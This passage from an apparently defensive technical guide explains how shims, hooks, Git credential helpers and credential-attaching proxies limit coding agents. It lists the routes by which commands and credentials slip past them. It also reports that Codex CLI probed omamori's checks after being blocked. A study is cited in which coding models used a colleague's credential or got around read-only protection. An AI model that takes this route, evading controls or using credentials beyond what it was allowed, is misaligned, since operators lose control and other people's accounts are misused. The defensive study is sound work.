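| Control | What it receives | Program named by full path | Shell built-in | Command inside a script that the line runs |
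|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim for each command | Final arguments | No | No | Yes, if the script uses the bare name |
| Replacement shell | Text of the line | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Shell trap | Text, one command at a time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patched shell | Program's path and final arguments | Yes | No | Only if the patched shell also runs the script |
| Harness hook | Text of the line | Yes | Yes | No |

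Shims and hooks can each catch commands that the other misses. A shim can catch a deletion inside a build script when the hook received only the script's name. Programs called by their full path bypass the shim, but a hook can catch them. omamori uses both for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but only shims for other agents.

### Reading a command before the shell does

An MCP proxy has to interpret a call's arguments the same way the server will. A hook on shell commands has a much harder job, because it has to predict how the shell will interpret a line that can contain quoting, substitution and nesting.

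Apache Magpie's checker shows how much work this takes. Most of its rules concern Git and GitHub's `gh` client. It splits the command line wherever Bash would start a new command, and it also checks inside subshells and substitutions. When a program such as `nohup` or `env` is used to run another command, it checks that command. If the line passes a string of commands to a second shell, the checker checks that string too, but only one level deep. It refuses anything deeper that names `git` or `gh`.

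The checker refuses a line with unbalanced quotes if the line mentions `git` or `gh`, and allows other lines it can't parse. It also refuses a command whose name isn't literal text, because the shell could expand a variable or wildcard into any name. These rules will sometimes block legitimate commands, so the refusal message includes a simpler form, such as putting a long commit message in a file.

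Claude Code's permission rules also match the text of a command. Claude Code strips a fixed list of wrappers such as `timeout` before comparing, so a rule for `npm test` also matches `timeout 30 npm test`. The list leaves out tools that run a command inside a development environment or container, so an allow rule for one of those tools followed by a wildcard approves any command that comes next. Anthropic recommends writing a rule for each inner command instead.

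Rules about arguments are weaker than rules about programs. Anthropic's example is a pattern meant to let `curl` contact only GitHub, which stops matching if the options come before the address, the protocol changes, or the address is in a variable. A domain rule in an egress proxy doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the command.

Some input never appears in the text of a command. Magpie notes that Codex doesn't check again when an agent types into a program that is already running. If the agent writes a script in one step and runs it in another, the hook receives a harmless-looking command that names the script. Magpie says its checker doesn't cover this case, since the agent could write the same file with its built-in tools.

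### Effects without a matching name

Shims and command-text rules identify actions by how an agent requests them, but the same effect can happen in other ways. These fall into the following classes, each with its own cause.

The first is a program started by its full path. Neither the shell nor the library functions search `PATH` for it, so the shim never runs. This can happen without bad intent, since many ordinary scripts use full paths to be sure of getting the right program. The shim is also bypassed when a process changes `PATH` or receives a different one. `sudo`, which runs a command with another user's rights, does this, so omamori blocks commands that it detects running with elevated rights.

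Shell built-ins and redirections don't start a program either. When a line sends a command's output to a file, the shell itself opens the file and empties it if it already exists, so the file's contents can be lost without any command whose name suggests deletion. Claude Code checks the target of a redirection against its file rules, which a shim can't do.

Interpreters and libraries can do what a listed command does without running it by name. Python can delete a directory tree, and a Git library can push a branch without running `git`. The harness's own file tools also bypass the shims, so no shim receives the edit in action 2. omamori doesn't detect deletion through an interpreter and treats it as out of scope, on the grounds that there have been no real incidents in the agents it supports. That is rather weak evidence, because the shim can't log deletions it doesn't detect.

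All of these ultimately rely on system calls. `rm` deletes a file by making a system call, and any program with the user's permissions can make the same call. No list of command names can cover every program that could have the same effect, because an agent that can write and run code can always create a program with a new name.

Finally, a shim can check a program only before it starts. Once the shim calls `exec`, the real program replaces it in the process, so the shim can't observe what follows. In action 3, a shim can approve the package manager but can't check what the install script's own code does. If that script runs `curl` by name, a `curl` shim will catch the call, but not if the script opens the connection itself. Even commands that sound safe can run other code. Claude Code asks for approval when a command changes to a different directory and then runs Git there, because a repository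 can contain hooks that Git executes. A shim also can't intercept commands that a client runs on another machine or in a container, because programs there use a different `PATH`.

In Toyoda and colleagues' terms, all of these actions are bypassed rather than prevented, so a deletion that misses the `rm` shim succeeds.

### When a missed match is safe

Matching text is unreliable in every kind of rule, but the consequences differ. They depend on what happens to a command that no rule matches. In Claude Code, the same pattern syntax serves four purposes:

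| Purpose of the rule | If the rule misses a command it should match | If it matches a command it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Other rules and the permission mode decide, so the command may run | Claude Code blocks legitimate work |
| Ask | The command may run without the intended prompt | The user gets a needless prompt |
| Allow | In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt | The command runs without review |
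| Exempt from the sandbox (`excludedCommands`) | The command stays in the sandbox | The command runs with the user's full access |

A rule for the `docker` client matches the command's text, so it misses calls that the agent makes by full path or through a script. A deny rule then fails to stop the command, and an exemption leaves it confined. Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

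Deny rules should therefore match broadly and allow rules narrowly, as they do in Claude Code. A deny rule applies if any command in a line matches it, even one inside a loop or a substitution, while an exemption applies only if every command in the line matches. A deny rule also ignores any variable assignment in front of a command, while an allow rule ignores only those known to be safe. The coding agent Devin takes the same approach to exemptions, and keeps a command in its sandbox if it can't parse it.

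The serious risk with an exemption is a pattern that matches too much. An entry for every `docker` command exempts everything `docker` can do. Anthropic also warns about patterns that cover an interpreter or a script in the working directory, because Claude could write a script and then run it outside the sandbox. If a tool needs only one more directory or network host, granting that access is safer because the tool stays in the sandbox.

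A missed exemption can still cause problems, because the command may fail in the sandbox and Claude may then ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode the user decides, unless an allow rule matches the command. The rule then approves the unsandboxed run too, which someone who wrote it to save a few prompts may not have meant to allow. Operators can turn off these retries, so that a missed exemption leads only to a failed command.

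### What shims are good for

Despite these limits, shims are easy to deploy and work almost anywhere. They require control over the environment in which the agent starts, but no special kernel features or support from the harness. An operator can test one from a terminal without running a model. Shims also add little delay. Rampart reports an overhead of about a millisecond per command, most of it for the request to its local server. omamori reports that its hook takes about 57 microseconds to allow a command and about 1 microsecond to block one, excluding process startup. These are the developers' own measurements, but even a delay ten times longer would be small compared with the time a model takes to write a command.

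They can also apply rules that would be hard to apply in a sandbox or an egress proxy. Magpie stops an agent from posting a comment that notifies people other than the author of the pull request or issue, and from naming a security vulnerability in the text of a public pull request. Both actions use a permitted program, a permitted host and a valid token, so a sandbox would allow them. An egress proxy would have to decrypt the request and interpret the hosting service's API to find the text.

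Unlike a written instruction, such a rule also doesn't depend on the model following it. This matters because, as Apache Magpie points out, a single lapse can publish an embargoed vulnerability. The checker's refusal message also includes an alternative, such as writing a person's name in a form that doesn't notify them. A bare "permission denied" from the kernel gives the model much less information.

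These strengths apply to mistakes, such as deleting the wrong directory or force-pushing out of habit. An agent that makes a mistake usually writes the command in its common form, which the rules cover. omamori's description claims that agents cannot bypass its protection, but the same page lists interpreters and disguised commands among the things it doesn't detect. The solomonneas.dev guide is more careful and warns against relying on shims as the only boundary for hostile code.

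It isn't always clear whether an agent has made a mistake or is trying to get around a control. omamori's developer describes a case from 23 April 2026 in which Codex CLI, while trying to log in to an outside service, attempted to read its own configuration file. omamori blocked the reads, with a message that wrongly called them an attempt to edit the file. Codex then tried a command that reports how omamori would treat a given action, and omamori blocked that too. Codex eventually found the proper login command in the help text and completed the login through the browser. This is one incident on one developer's machine, and Codex did not get past the controls. But its first response to being blocked was to investigate how omamori worked, although nobody had asked it to get around the controls.

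## Git credential helpers: deciding who receives a secret

When the agent pushes its branch over HTTPS in action 5, Git requests a username and a password or token from a credential helper. The helper controls the secret itself, whereas a shim checks a command and then lets it run with whatever secrets the command can find. If the agent bypasses the helper and has no other source of tokens, the server will reject the push. But the helper decides with very little information, and it can't affect what happens after it hands over the token.

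### When Git asks, and in what order

By default, Git first contacts the server without credentials and looks for them only if the server returns status 401, which means it requires a login. A server normally lets anyone fetch from a public repository, so it doesn't return a 401, and Git's test suite confirms that no helper runs in this case.

After a 401, Git checks its configuration, runs the helpers, and then prompts for anything still missing. Git passes the prompt to a program named in the `GIT_ASKPASS` variable, the `core.askPass` setting or the `SSH_ASKPASS` variable, in that order. If none is set, Git prompts in the terminal.

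The `credential.helper` setting names the helper. For a bare name such as `foo`, Git runs `git credential-foo`, which users often install in a `PATH` directory. A full path avoids that search, and with it the problems of search order that affect shims. Git adds one word to the helper's command line to indicate the operation:

- `get` requests credentials.
- `store` offers the helper credentials that worked, so that it can save them.
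- `erase` tells the helper to delete credentials that the server rejected.

An operator can configure several helpers. Git asks them in turn, and each may supply a username, a password or nothing. Git stops as soon as it has a username and a password that has not expired. An empty value in the configuration clears the helpers listed so far, so an operator can remove inherited helpers and leave only one that applies a policy:

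```
[credential]
    helper =
    helper = /opt/agent-policy/git-helper
    useHttpPath = true
```

The last line matters because Git normally leaves the repository's path out of requests for HTTP and HTTPS credentials. Without the path, the helper receives the host but can't determine which repository the agent is trying to access.

An agent that can edit the repository's local configuration can override these settings. Local configuration takes precedence over the user's, so the agent can clear the list of credential helpers too. The push then fails unless the agent has another source of credentials.

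### One push, from request to reply

In action 5, Git contacts the hosting service, here under the invented name `codehost.example`, and receives a 401. It starts the helper with the word `get`, writes these lines to the helper's standard input and then closes that input:

```
capability[]=authtype
capability[]=state
protocol=https
host=codehost.example
path=acme/billing.git
wwwauth[]=Basic realm="codehost.example"
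```

The lines follow a request in Git's own tests, apart from the path and the invented names. The `capability[]` lines list optional features that the helper may use in its reply. The `wwwauth[]` line repeats the server's description of the kind of login it accepts. Git would also add a username if the remote's address or the configuration contained one.

The helper approves the request and writes its reply to standard output:

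```
username=x-access-token
password=EXAMPLE-SHORT-LIVED-TOKEN
password_expiry_utc=1796119200
```

The last value is a time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. Git contacts the server again with the username and token. When the server accepts them, Git runs the helper once more, with the word `store`:

```
protocol=https
host=codehost.example
path=acme/billing.git
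username=x-access-token
password=EXAMPLE-SHORT-LIVED-TOKEN
password_expiry_utc=1796119200
```

A helper that creates a new token each time has nothing to save when Git calls it with `store`, but it can log the call as evidence that the server accepted the token. Git ignores any output from the helper during this call.

### Refusing, asking and issuing tokens

A policy helper can check a request's `protocol` and `host` against a list. To refuse the request, it must return `quit=1`, because after an empty reply Git would try the next helper and might prompt for a password. `quit=1` makes Git skip both steps, so the push fails. The helper can also write an explanation to its error output, which the harness will usually add to the model's input.

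A credential helper can also ask a person before it replies, much as an MCP proxy can hold a call, because Git waits for the reply. If the harness limits how long a command can run, a slow answer may arrive too late. For unattended agents, setting `credential.interactive=false` stops Git's own prompts, and some helpers respect it too.

The third option, a new token for each request, protects the most. Chinmina's *Git credentials format* documents the exchange for GitHub. The helper returns an installation token, which GitHub issues to a registered app rather than to a person. The username is conventionally `x-access-token`, though GitHub accepts any value. A helper that receives the repository's path can limit the token to that repository. If the path is missing, the helper should refuse the request, because the token would otherwise cover every repository the app can reach.

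The helper runs with the agent's permissions, so the app's private key should stay in a service outside the agent's environment, and the helper should only pass requests to that service.

### What the request leaves out

The attributes that Git documents for this protocol describe a place and a login. None of them describes an action, so the helper lacks most of what a reviewer would want to know about action 5:

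- The operation is missing. If the agent fetches from a private repository or pushes to it, the helper receives the same lines.
- The branch is missing. A push to `fix-rounding` and a forced push that overwrites `main` look alike.
- The content is missing, so the helper can't check the commits for secrets or unwanted changes.
- The request contains no trace of the instruction behind it, which may have come from the developer or from the stranger who wrote the issue.

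A credential helper therefore cannot apply a rule such as "the agent may fetch but not push" by reading the request. *Granite* (2025) describes a controller for tokens in GitHub's automated jobs that can distinguish fetches from pushes, but it uses a proxy that receives the HTTP requests. A person asked to approve the helper's request cannot tell the two apart either, so they are approving access to a repository, not a particular change.

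A helper could look for clues elsewhere, such as in the command line of the Git process that started it. These clues are weak because the agent controls that process and other programs use the helper too. Git LFS, an extension for large files, requests credentials through the same protocol. Scripts can also run the lookup as an ordinary Git command that prints the password to standard output, so the helper can't assume that a Git operation will follow its reply.

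### After the token leaves the helper

Once the helper replies, a process that the agent started has the token in plain text. It can keep a copy and reuse it without running the helper. If the token permits more than pushing, the agent can also use it to call the hosting service's API, which doesn't involve the helper.

Git uses the expiry time in the helper's reply to ignore an expired password, but any other program can keep trying the token, and only the hosting service can make it stop working. If a helper reports a shorter lifetime than the token has, Git asks for credentials more often, but a stolen copy works for just as long.

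Git can also spread the token further than the operator intended. After a successful login, it offers the credentials to every configured helper, and each may save them. Of the helpers that come with Git, `cache` keeps credentials in memory for a short time and `store` keeps them on disk indefinitely. A helper that supports the newer features can mark a reply as `ephemeral` to signal that other helpers should not save it, but they still can.

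The order of helpers then determines whether the policy still applies. For example, an operator might put `cache` ahead of the policy helper to avoid repeated delays, and leave the path setting off. On the agent's first push to `acme/billing`, the cache is empty, so the policy helper runs and approves the request. If the agent then pushes to `acme/payroll`, the cache returns the password it has stored for the same host, so the policy helper never runs. The server rejects that push if the token covers only `acme/billing`, but accepts it if the token has broad access.

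Turning on the path setting stops the cache from reusing the token for a different repository, but a later push to another branch of `acme/billing` still uses the cached token. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered authority. An operator who wants every request checked should configure only the policy helper, although the agent may still keep its own copy of the token.

### Logins that never involve the helper

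Several ordinary ways of reaching the same hosting service don't use the helper:

| Route | Source of the secret | Why the policy helper doesn't run |
|---|---|---|
| SSH remote | A private key, or an SSH agent that holds it | SSH has its own login method |
| Token in the remote's URL | Git's configuration or the command line | Git already has a username and password |
| Token in a configured HTTP header | Git's configuration | Git sends the header itself, so the server has no reason to answer 401 |
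| Command-line client for the hosting service | An environment variable or the client's own store | The client talks to the service directly |
| Git library inside another program | That program's code | The program supplies credentials in its own way |
| Helper earlier in the list | Memory or disk | Git has a complete answer and stops asking |

Some of these are easy to overlook because routine software sets them up. For example, *Granite* notes that GitHub's standard action for checking out code stores its token in Git's configuration for later steps. Git's `http.extraHeader` setting adds a configured header to its requests, so a token placed there is sent with every request the setting applies to.

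Action 6 has the same gap. *Clone2Leak* (RyotaK, 2025) reproduces the code that GitHub's command-line client, `gh`, used to choose a token. `gh` tried environment variables first and its saved login last. A developer who has logged in to `gh` has therefore given the agent a second set of credentials, possibly with wider access than the set the helper protects.

An agent whose first attempt fails may go looking for these other credentials. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had three coding models continue them while another language model simulated the user and the tool results. In one scenario, the server was supposed to reject the agent's own credential during a push, and a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. Each coding model used the colleague's credential in 1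 to 6 of the 100 sessions, with DeepSeek V4 Pro doing so most often. In one session, it noted in its reasoning that switching accounts might be risky, then switched and opened the pull request in the colleague's name.

These rates come from simulated environments, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. They may also understate how often the models would do this after seeing the colleague's credential, because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it.

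In a second scenario, where a file was read-only, the models tried to get around the protection far more often, in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. An explicit project rule against doing so reduced this to zero for two of the models and to 13 for Kimi K3. A refusal with a clear reason may therefore work better than a bare login error, but it is safer to leave no other usable credential within the agent's reach.

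### Secrets released for the wrong host

A policy helper relies on Git to name the correct host. Several vulnerabilities have made this unreliable, usually because an attacker could craft a URL that Git and the helper interpreted differently. A repository can include such a URL in its list of submodules, which are other repositories nested inside it, and Git may fetch these from addresses that the user never reads.

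On 14 April 2020, Git (2020) disclosed that an encoded newline in a URL could insert extra lines into Git's request to a credential helper (CVE-2020-5260). The helper could then look up the password for one server while Git sent it to another, and the attacker could choose both servers. Felix Wilhelm of Google Project Zero found the flaw, and Git fixed it by rejecting newlines in the values it sends to helpers.

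Six days later, Git (2020) reported a related flaw (CVE-2020-11008). Other malformed URLs could still produce a request with no protocol or host. Git's `store` and `cache` helpers, along with a macOS keychain helper, treated the missing fields as matching anything and returned some saved password, although the attacker couldn't choose which. Git Credential Manager for Windows was not affected. According to GitHub's *Git credential helper vulnerability announced (Update)*, the corrected versions of Git don't run the helper for such URLs.

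The 2020 fixes blocked newlines but not carriage returns. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-52006*, some programming platforms, including .NET and Node.js, treat a lone carriage return as the end of a line. RyotaK found that GitHub Desktop and Git Credential Manager both did this, so the host they read from a request could differ from the one Git was contacting. Git LFS let even newlines through, because it read an address from a file in the repository and passed it to the helper without going through Git's own check.

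The Git project released fixes on 14 January 2025, and GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* advised users to upgrade to version 2.48.1. Git now rejects carriage returns by default, which protects users even if their helper still misreads them. The `credential.protectProtocol` setting controls this check. LWN notes that the carriage-return flaw did not affect SSH logins. The same release fixed a flaw in password prompts that let a crafted URL make Git display a misleading hostname. Git now encodes control characters in displayed names by default.

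RyotaK also found flaws that character checks could not catch. In GitHub Codespaces, a cloud development environment, the helper returned its token without checking which host the request was for. Git did not compare the host named in the reply with the server it was contacting, so any server that hosted a repository could receive the token. GitHub first configured Git to use the helper only for GitHub's own host, then added a check inside the helper. The `gh` client had a similar flaw and, when certain environment variables were set, could send a token to a host unrelated to GitHub.

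A correct credential check still fails if it receives the wrong address. In 2026, Julia's *JLSEC-2026-1372* described this flaw in libgit2, a library that programs use for Git operations. When a server redirected libgit2 to another host that required a login, libgit2 gave the program's credential code the original address. The code approved the original host, which it trusted, and libgit2 sent the password to the new one. Versions 1.8.6 and 1.9.5 fix this. Docker Scout's *GHSA-3xc5-wrhm-f963* reports that go-git, another Git library, could also send credentials to a host it had been redirected to.

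To avoid the known mistakes, a policy helper should split the request only at newlines, refuse it if the protocol or host is missing, and return a token only for an exact match. Limiting the helper to the intended host in Git's configuration, as RyotaK suggests, is also worthwhile, although Git may then prompt for credentials on other hosts instead of refusing.

### Limits on the server

Once the agent has a token, only the hosting service can limit how the agent uses it. The operator sets most of these limits before the task starts, by choosing which repositories the token covers, what it permits there and how long it lasts.

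In the example task, the agent needs a token that can push code and open a pull request in `acme/billing`, but not one that can merge the pull request or change the automated jobs that the service runs. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) similarly advises against giving agents that only sort and label issues a token that can push code, edit those jobs or merge. Narrow tokens also partly make up for the helper's inability to tell a fetch from a push. For every other repository, the helper can issue a read-only token, so the agent can fetch code but the server will reject a push.

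A developer's own token is often far too broad for this. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that if a developer connects Claude Code's cloud sessions with a `gh` token, sessions can start on any repository that token can access. Installing an app on selected repositories instead limits which private repositories the sessions can reach.

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a leaked token, but even with a token that expires after an hour, an agent has plenty of time to push to the wrong branch or copy a repository.

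Branch rules control the push itself. The hosting service receives the account, repository, branch and commits, so it can apply rules that the helper can't. Administrators can typically forbid direct pushes to a branch, prevent anyone from overwriting its history, and require another person's approval before a merge. If `main` has these protections, the agent can still push `fix-rounding`, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. The rules apply whether the push arrives over HTTPS or SSH, and whether the token is new or cached.

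A server can also refuse a push because of its contents. In 2020, GitHub blocked pushes that contained malicious submodule lists, which partly protected people who had not yet updated Git.

However, hosting services often let administrators exempt certain people from branch rules, and an agent that uses an exempt developer's token gets the same exemption. Giving the agent a separate account avoids this and makes its pushes identifiable in the service's records. An agent whose token has write access can still push to branches without rules, and one such push may be enough to start an automated build that runs the agent's code.

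## Proxies that attach the credential themselves

Unlike a credential helper, a credential-attaching proxy keeps the real token out of the agent's environment. The environment holds either a worthless placeholder string or a local credential that only the proxy accepts. The agent sends its request with this stand-in, and the proxy checks the request and adds the real token before passing it to the service, so the agent can use the token's authority without being able to copy the token.

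### From placeholder to authenticated request

Suppose that the agent opens the pull request in action 6 with `gh`:

1. Before the task, the operator stores the real token outside the sandbox and sets `GH_TOKEN` inside it to a placeholder.
2. `gh` reads the variable, takes the placeholder for a token and puts it in the request's `Authorization` header.
3. The proxy terminates TLS and checks the request's host, method and path.
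4. If its rules permit the request, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection.
5. GitHub creates the pull request, and the proxy relays the response.

*Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes this arrangement for agents that Google hosts through its Gemini API. The placeholder is needed because `gh` checks for a token before it sends anything. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, gives its placeholder the `ghp_` prefix of a real GitHub token and replaces it with the real token only on calls to `api.github.com`. Any other recipient gets a useless string.

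The proxy should replace the placeholder only where the service expects a credential, as Google's does in the `Authorization` header. If it replaced the string anywhere in a request, an agent could write the placeholder in a public comment and the proxy would publish the real token.

Some designs need no placeholder. deer's *Network & Auth Proxy* documents an open-source tool that runs Claude Code in a sandbox. Claude Code sends its requests for Anthropic's API over plain HTTP, without credentials. One proxy checks the domain and passes the request through a Unix socket to a second proxy on the host, which adds the token and connects over HTTPS. If the service returns 401, the second proxy refreshes the token and tries again, so a long task can continue after the token expires. But any process in the sandbox can send such a request, including the install script in action 3. A placeholder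 in an environment variable would do little to prevent this, because child processes inherit the variable.

### Anthropic's Git proxy

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine, by default on Anthropic's infrastructure. Git inside the machine logs in to a proxy with a credential that Anthropic creates for this purpose. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks the credential and the contents of the Git interaction, such as whether a push goes only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

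Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* sets out the current rules. A push works only against the session's current working branch, while cloning, fetching and pull request operations work normally. Requests to GitHub's API reach only repositories attached to the session, and the proxy rejects others with status 403 (Forbidden). In the example task, the agent could push `fix-rounding` and open the pull request, but a direct push to `main` would fail.

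The proxy works independently of the session's network setting, so setting network access to "None" does not cut the agent off from GitHub.

For `gh` and similar tools, `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN` contain the placeholder `proxy-injected` when the proxy handles the login. A user can instead set a real token in either variable, for example to make one script work, and Anthropic then passes it into the virtual machine unchanged. That removes the proxy's main benefit for that token, because every command the agent runs can read it, as can anyone else who uses the same environment.

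The guarantee also depends on where the session runs. In environments that Anthropic hosts, the GitHub credentials stay encrypted on its servers. An organisation that hosts its own environment decides how pushes work there, and its machines use Anthropic's Git proxy only if the organisation opts in.

### What the proxy can read in a push

Unlike a credential helper, a proxy that reads HTTP requests can tell a fetch from a push by the URL, because Git uses a different service for each. The server runs `git-upload-pack` to send data for a fetch and `git-receive-pack` to accept data from a push. A rule that allows only `git-upload-pack` makes a repository read-only for the agent, even if the token permits writing.

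For action 5, Git begins by requesting `/acme/billing.git/info/refs?service=git-receive-pack` to find out which branches the server has. This request announces a push but doesn't name the branch. If the server requires a login at this stage, the proxy has to attach the real token before it can check the branch. Git then sends a second request, shown here with invented values and a line break after each part:

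```
POST /acme/billing.git/git-receive-pack HTTP/1.1
Host: codehost.example
Authorization: Basic [local credential]
Content-Type: application/x-git-receive-pack-request

007c0000000000000000000000000000000000000000 8c1f0a6e2b7d94f3a5c0e1d2b3f4a5968778695a refs/heads/fix-rounding\0 report-status
0000
PACK[commits and files]
```

The first four characters of the long line give its length. The line then gives the branch's current commit, the commit it should point to, and the branch's full name. The current commit is all zeros because the branch doesn't exist yet. If the second value were all zeros, the command would delete the branch. The text after `\0`, a zero byte, lists optional features, and `0000` ends the list of commands.

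The proxy compares `refs/heads/fix-rounding` with the branch recorded for the session. They match, so it replaces the local credential with the real token and forwards the request. The server stores the commits and reports `ok refs/heads/fix-rounding`. If the command had named `refs/heads/main`, the proxy could have refused it before any commits reached the server.

One push can update several branches, with a separate command for each, so the proxy has to check every command. Git also supports signed pushes, which, according to Git, carry the commands in a signed certificate instead of the ordinary list. A proxy that can't read these certificates should refuse signed pushes.

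Some facts about a push are still hard for the proxy to obtain. A command that overwrites a branch's history has the same form as one that adds to it. To distinguish them, the proxy would need information that the server has about how the branch's old and new commits are related. The files follow the command in a compressed format, so the proxy would need much of Git's functionality to search them for secrets. In a fetch, Git requests commits by their identifiers, so to restrict which branches the agent may read, the proxy would have to match identifiers to branch names.

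Checking an agent's requests and keeping the secret from the agent are separate measures, as NVIDIA's tutorial for its agent sandbox shows. The user pastes a real GitHub token into the conversation, but the agent's push still fails because the proxy's default policy permits only reading. NVIDIA's log of a similar refusal shows the host, the method `PUT`, the path of the file Claude tried to write and the rule that blocked the request. The pasted token remains exposed, however, and would work from any machine without such a proxy.

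### Masked variables and files

Claude Code's local sandbox can do something similar, which Anthropic calls masking, for any secret the operator lists. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder that changes each session, and the sandbox proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to permitted hosts.

The operator can name the hosts that may receive each secret. Without such a list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret in requests to every domain on the sandbox's allowlist. That is risky if the allowlist includes a shared platform, because a hostile install script could send the placeholder to an address there that its author controls, and the proxy would fill in the real token. For the same reason, Claude Code ignores masking rules in a repository's own settings, which could otherwise send a developer's secret to a host the repository's author chose.

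Masking also works for files on Linux, where sandboxed commands read a copy of the file with a placeholder in it. The operator can supply a pattern that marks which part is secret, so that `gh` can still read the rest of its configuration. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks the whole file, so tools that use the file to log in stop working in the sandbox.

If the proxy isn't set up to terminate TLS, the service receives the placeholder and rejects the login, so nothing leaks. But if the pattern for finding secrets in a file matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux skips the rule by default, and commands can read the real file. Anthropic recommends blocking the file if a pattern might miss a secret in it.

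Masking covers only sandboxed shell commands, so the operator needs a separate permission rule to stop Claude Code's built-in file tools from giving the model the original file.

### Daemons that run the command

A component outside the sandbox can run the whole command instead of adding a secret to a request. *claw-wrap* (dedene) documents an open-source tool that does this with a shim and a daemon, a program that runs continuously in the background. Inside the sandbox, command names such as `gh` point to the shim, a small wrapper. When the agent runs `gh repo list`, the shim signs the request with a shared key and sends it to the daemon through a Unix socket. The daemon checks the signature, the user account and a timestamp that expires after five seconds, then compares the arguments with a list of forbidden patterns. If none matches, it fetches the secret, runs the real `gh` with it and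 streams the output back.

This works with any command-line tool, whatever its protocol, and no proxy has to decrypt anything. An agent can bypass an ordinary shim by calling the real program directly, but here that gains it nothing because the sandbox doesn't contain the credential. The signature mainly keeps out processes that lack the key. The wrapper reads the key inside the sandbox, so the agent can presumably read it too and contact the daemon itself, though the daemon would still check the arguments.

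The weak point is the list of forbidden patterns, which has the same problems as other rules about command text. Some tools also print their own secrets. For example, `gh auth token` prints the developer's GitHub token, and Docker suggests that its sandbox users run it on the host so that the proxy can attach the token. If a daemon accepted that command from an agent, it would stream the token into the sandbox. The real tool also runs outside the sandbox, so an agent could reach outside the sandbox through any option that makes the tool read a local file or start another program. An operator would do better to list the permitted subcommands.

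Anthropic suggests a narrower form, in which an MCP server or custom tool accepts Git commands from the agent and passes them to a proxy on the host. The agent can then request only the operations the tool offers, but someone has to write a tool for each service.

### CapSeal, a research broker

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that gives the agent a handle for a specific kind of action. The agent first asks to use a named secret in a stated way, such as sending POST requests to one path on one host. If the policy permits this, the broker issues a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and number of calls. For each call, the broker checks the handle and a single-use number that prevents replays, then performs the action itself.

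For HTTP requests, the broker checks the host and path, rejects any login header that the agent supplies, limits the size of the request and checks that the body has the permitted structure. For SSH, it fixes the remote host, the user and the start of the command, limits the number of arguments and the amount of output, and verifies the server's key. Jin and colleagues chose not to forward an SSH agent, because forwarding would still let the sandbox do much of what the key allows. Existing workflows built on forwarding therefore have to change.

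The CapSeal paper compared its system with two baselines that gave the agent the secret directly, using scripted requests over real local HTTP and SSH connections. Each protocol had three scenarios: a legitimate task, a prompt asking for the secret, and an attempt to use the secret on a forbidden host, path or command.

| Outcome | Two baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 100% | 0% |
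| SSH secret leaked | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use, both protocols | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, both protocols | 100% | 100% |

The HTTP result confirms that the broker keeps the key out of the agent's output, which the design nearly guarantees. The tests provide no evidence that CapSeal reduces unauthorised use, because no attempts succeeded under the baselines either.

The checks add little delay. Across 500 measured requests per protocol, the median HTTP time rose from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds and the median SSH time rose from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds, excluding SSH connection setup. CapSeal was also faster than two other enforcement systems, but Jin and colleagues had rebuilt those from public descriptions and ran them without live models.

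### Using a token without having it

If hostile text in the issue takes over the agent in action 1, the agent can still send any request that the proxy permits. It can push harmful code to `fix-rounding` or copy private text into a pull request that outsiders can read. Cloak's developers state that their proxy, which keeps real credentials from agents on a developer's machine, "protects the credential, not the access". That protection is still a substantial gain, because a stolen token works from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it, whereas this misuse has to pass through the proxy, which can record it, and ends when the operator shuts the proxy down.

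The proxy's rules determine how much the agent can misuse the credential. deer limits GitHub API requests to paths under `/repos/` and `/graphql`. The `/repos/` paths cover every repository the token can reach, and `/graphql` handles both reads and writes, so a path rule can't allow one and block the other. Anthropic's branch check applies to `git push`, so it misses pull requests merged through the API, which change `main` without a push. The hosting service's branch rules are therefore still needed. The real token should also have narrow permissions, because a mistake in the proxy's rules could expose anything the token permits.

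### Signatures, new secrets and the proxy itself

To attach a secret, the proxy has to terminate TLS or act as the server in whatever protocol the client uses. Anthropic notes that a proxy relaying an encrypted tunnel can't add anything to the requests inside it. SSH and database connections need a proxy that understands their protocols, or a daemon that runs the client.

Substitution also fails when the secret never appears in the request. Amazon's cloud services, for example, require the client to sign the request with its secret key, and a client that has only a placeholder produces the wrong signature. Claude Code's proxy handles this by recognising the placeholder for the key's identifier and signing the request again with the real values. The operator must mask both the identifier and the secret, because otherwise the proxy can't recognise the request. The proxy can't recompute the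 signatures on streaming uploads or presigned URLs (links that carry their own signature), so it refuses them by default.

An agent can still obtain a working credential from a response that the proxy relays, because some services issue new ones on request, such as a temporary cloud login or another access token. Jin and colleagues list replayable session tokens among the things an agent must never obtain, and their broker removes credentials from HTTP responses. A filter can find the secret that the proxy itself attached, but it can easily miss a new one in an unfamiliar format. It is safer to block requests that create credentials, or to use a token that isn't allowed to create them.

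The proxy also concentrates risk, because it may hold secrets for many agents and services. If it matches a request to the wrong session, one agent can act with another's authority. This is the confused deputy problem, which also affects MCP proxies. Jin and colleagues call their broker a high-value target and propose running it in hardware-protected memory, but their prototype doesn't include this. They also assume that the attacker has no administrator access to the machine.

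### Compared with a credential helper

| Question | Credential helper | Credential-attaching proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends up holding the secret? | A process in the agent's environment | The proxy, which sends it only to the service |
| What is visible at decision time? | The protocol and host, and the repository if the operator turns this on | The whole request, including whether it is a fetch or a push and which branches a push changes |
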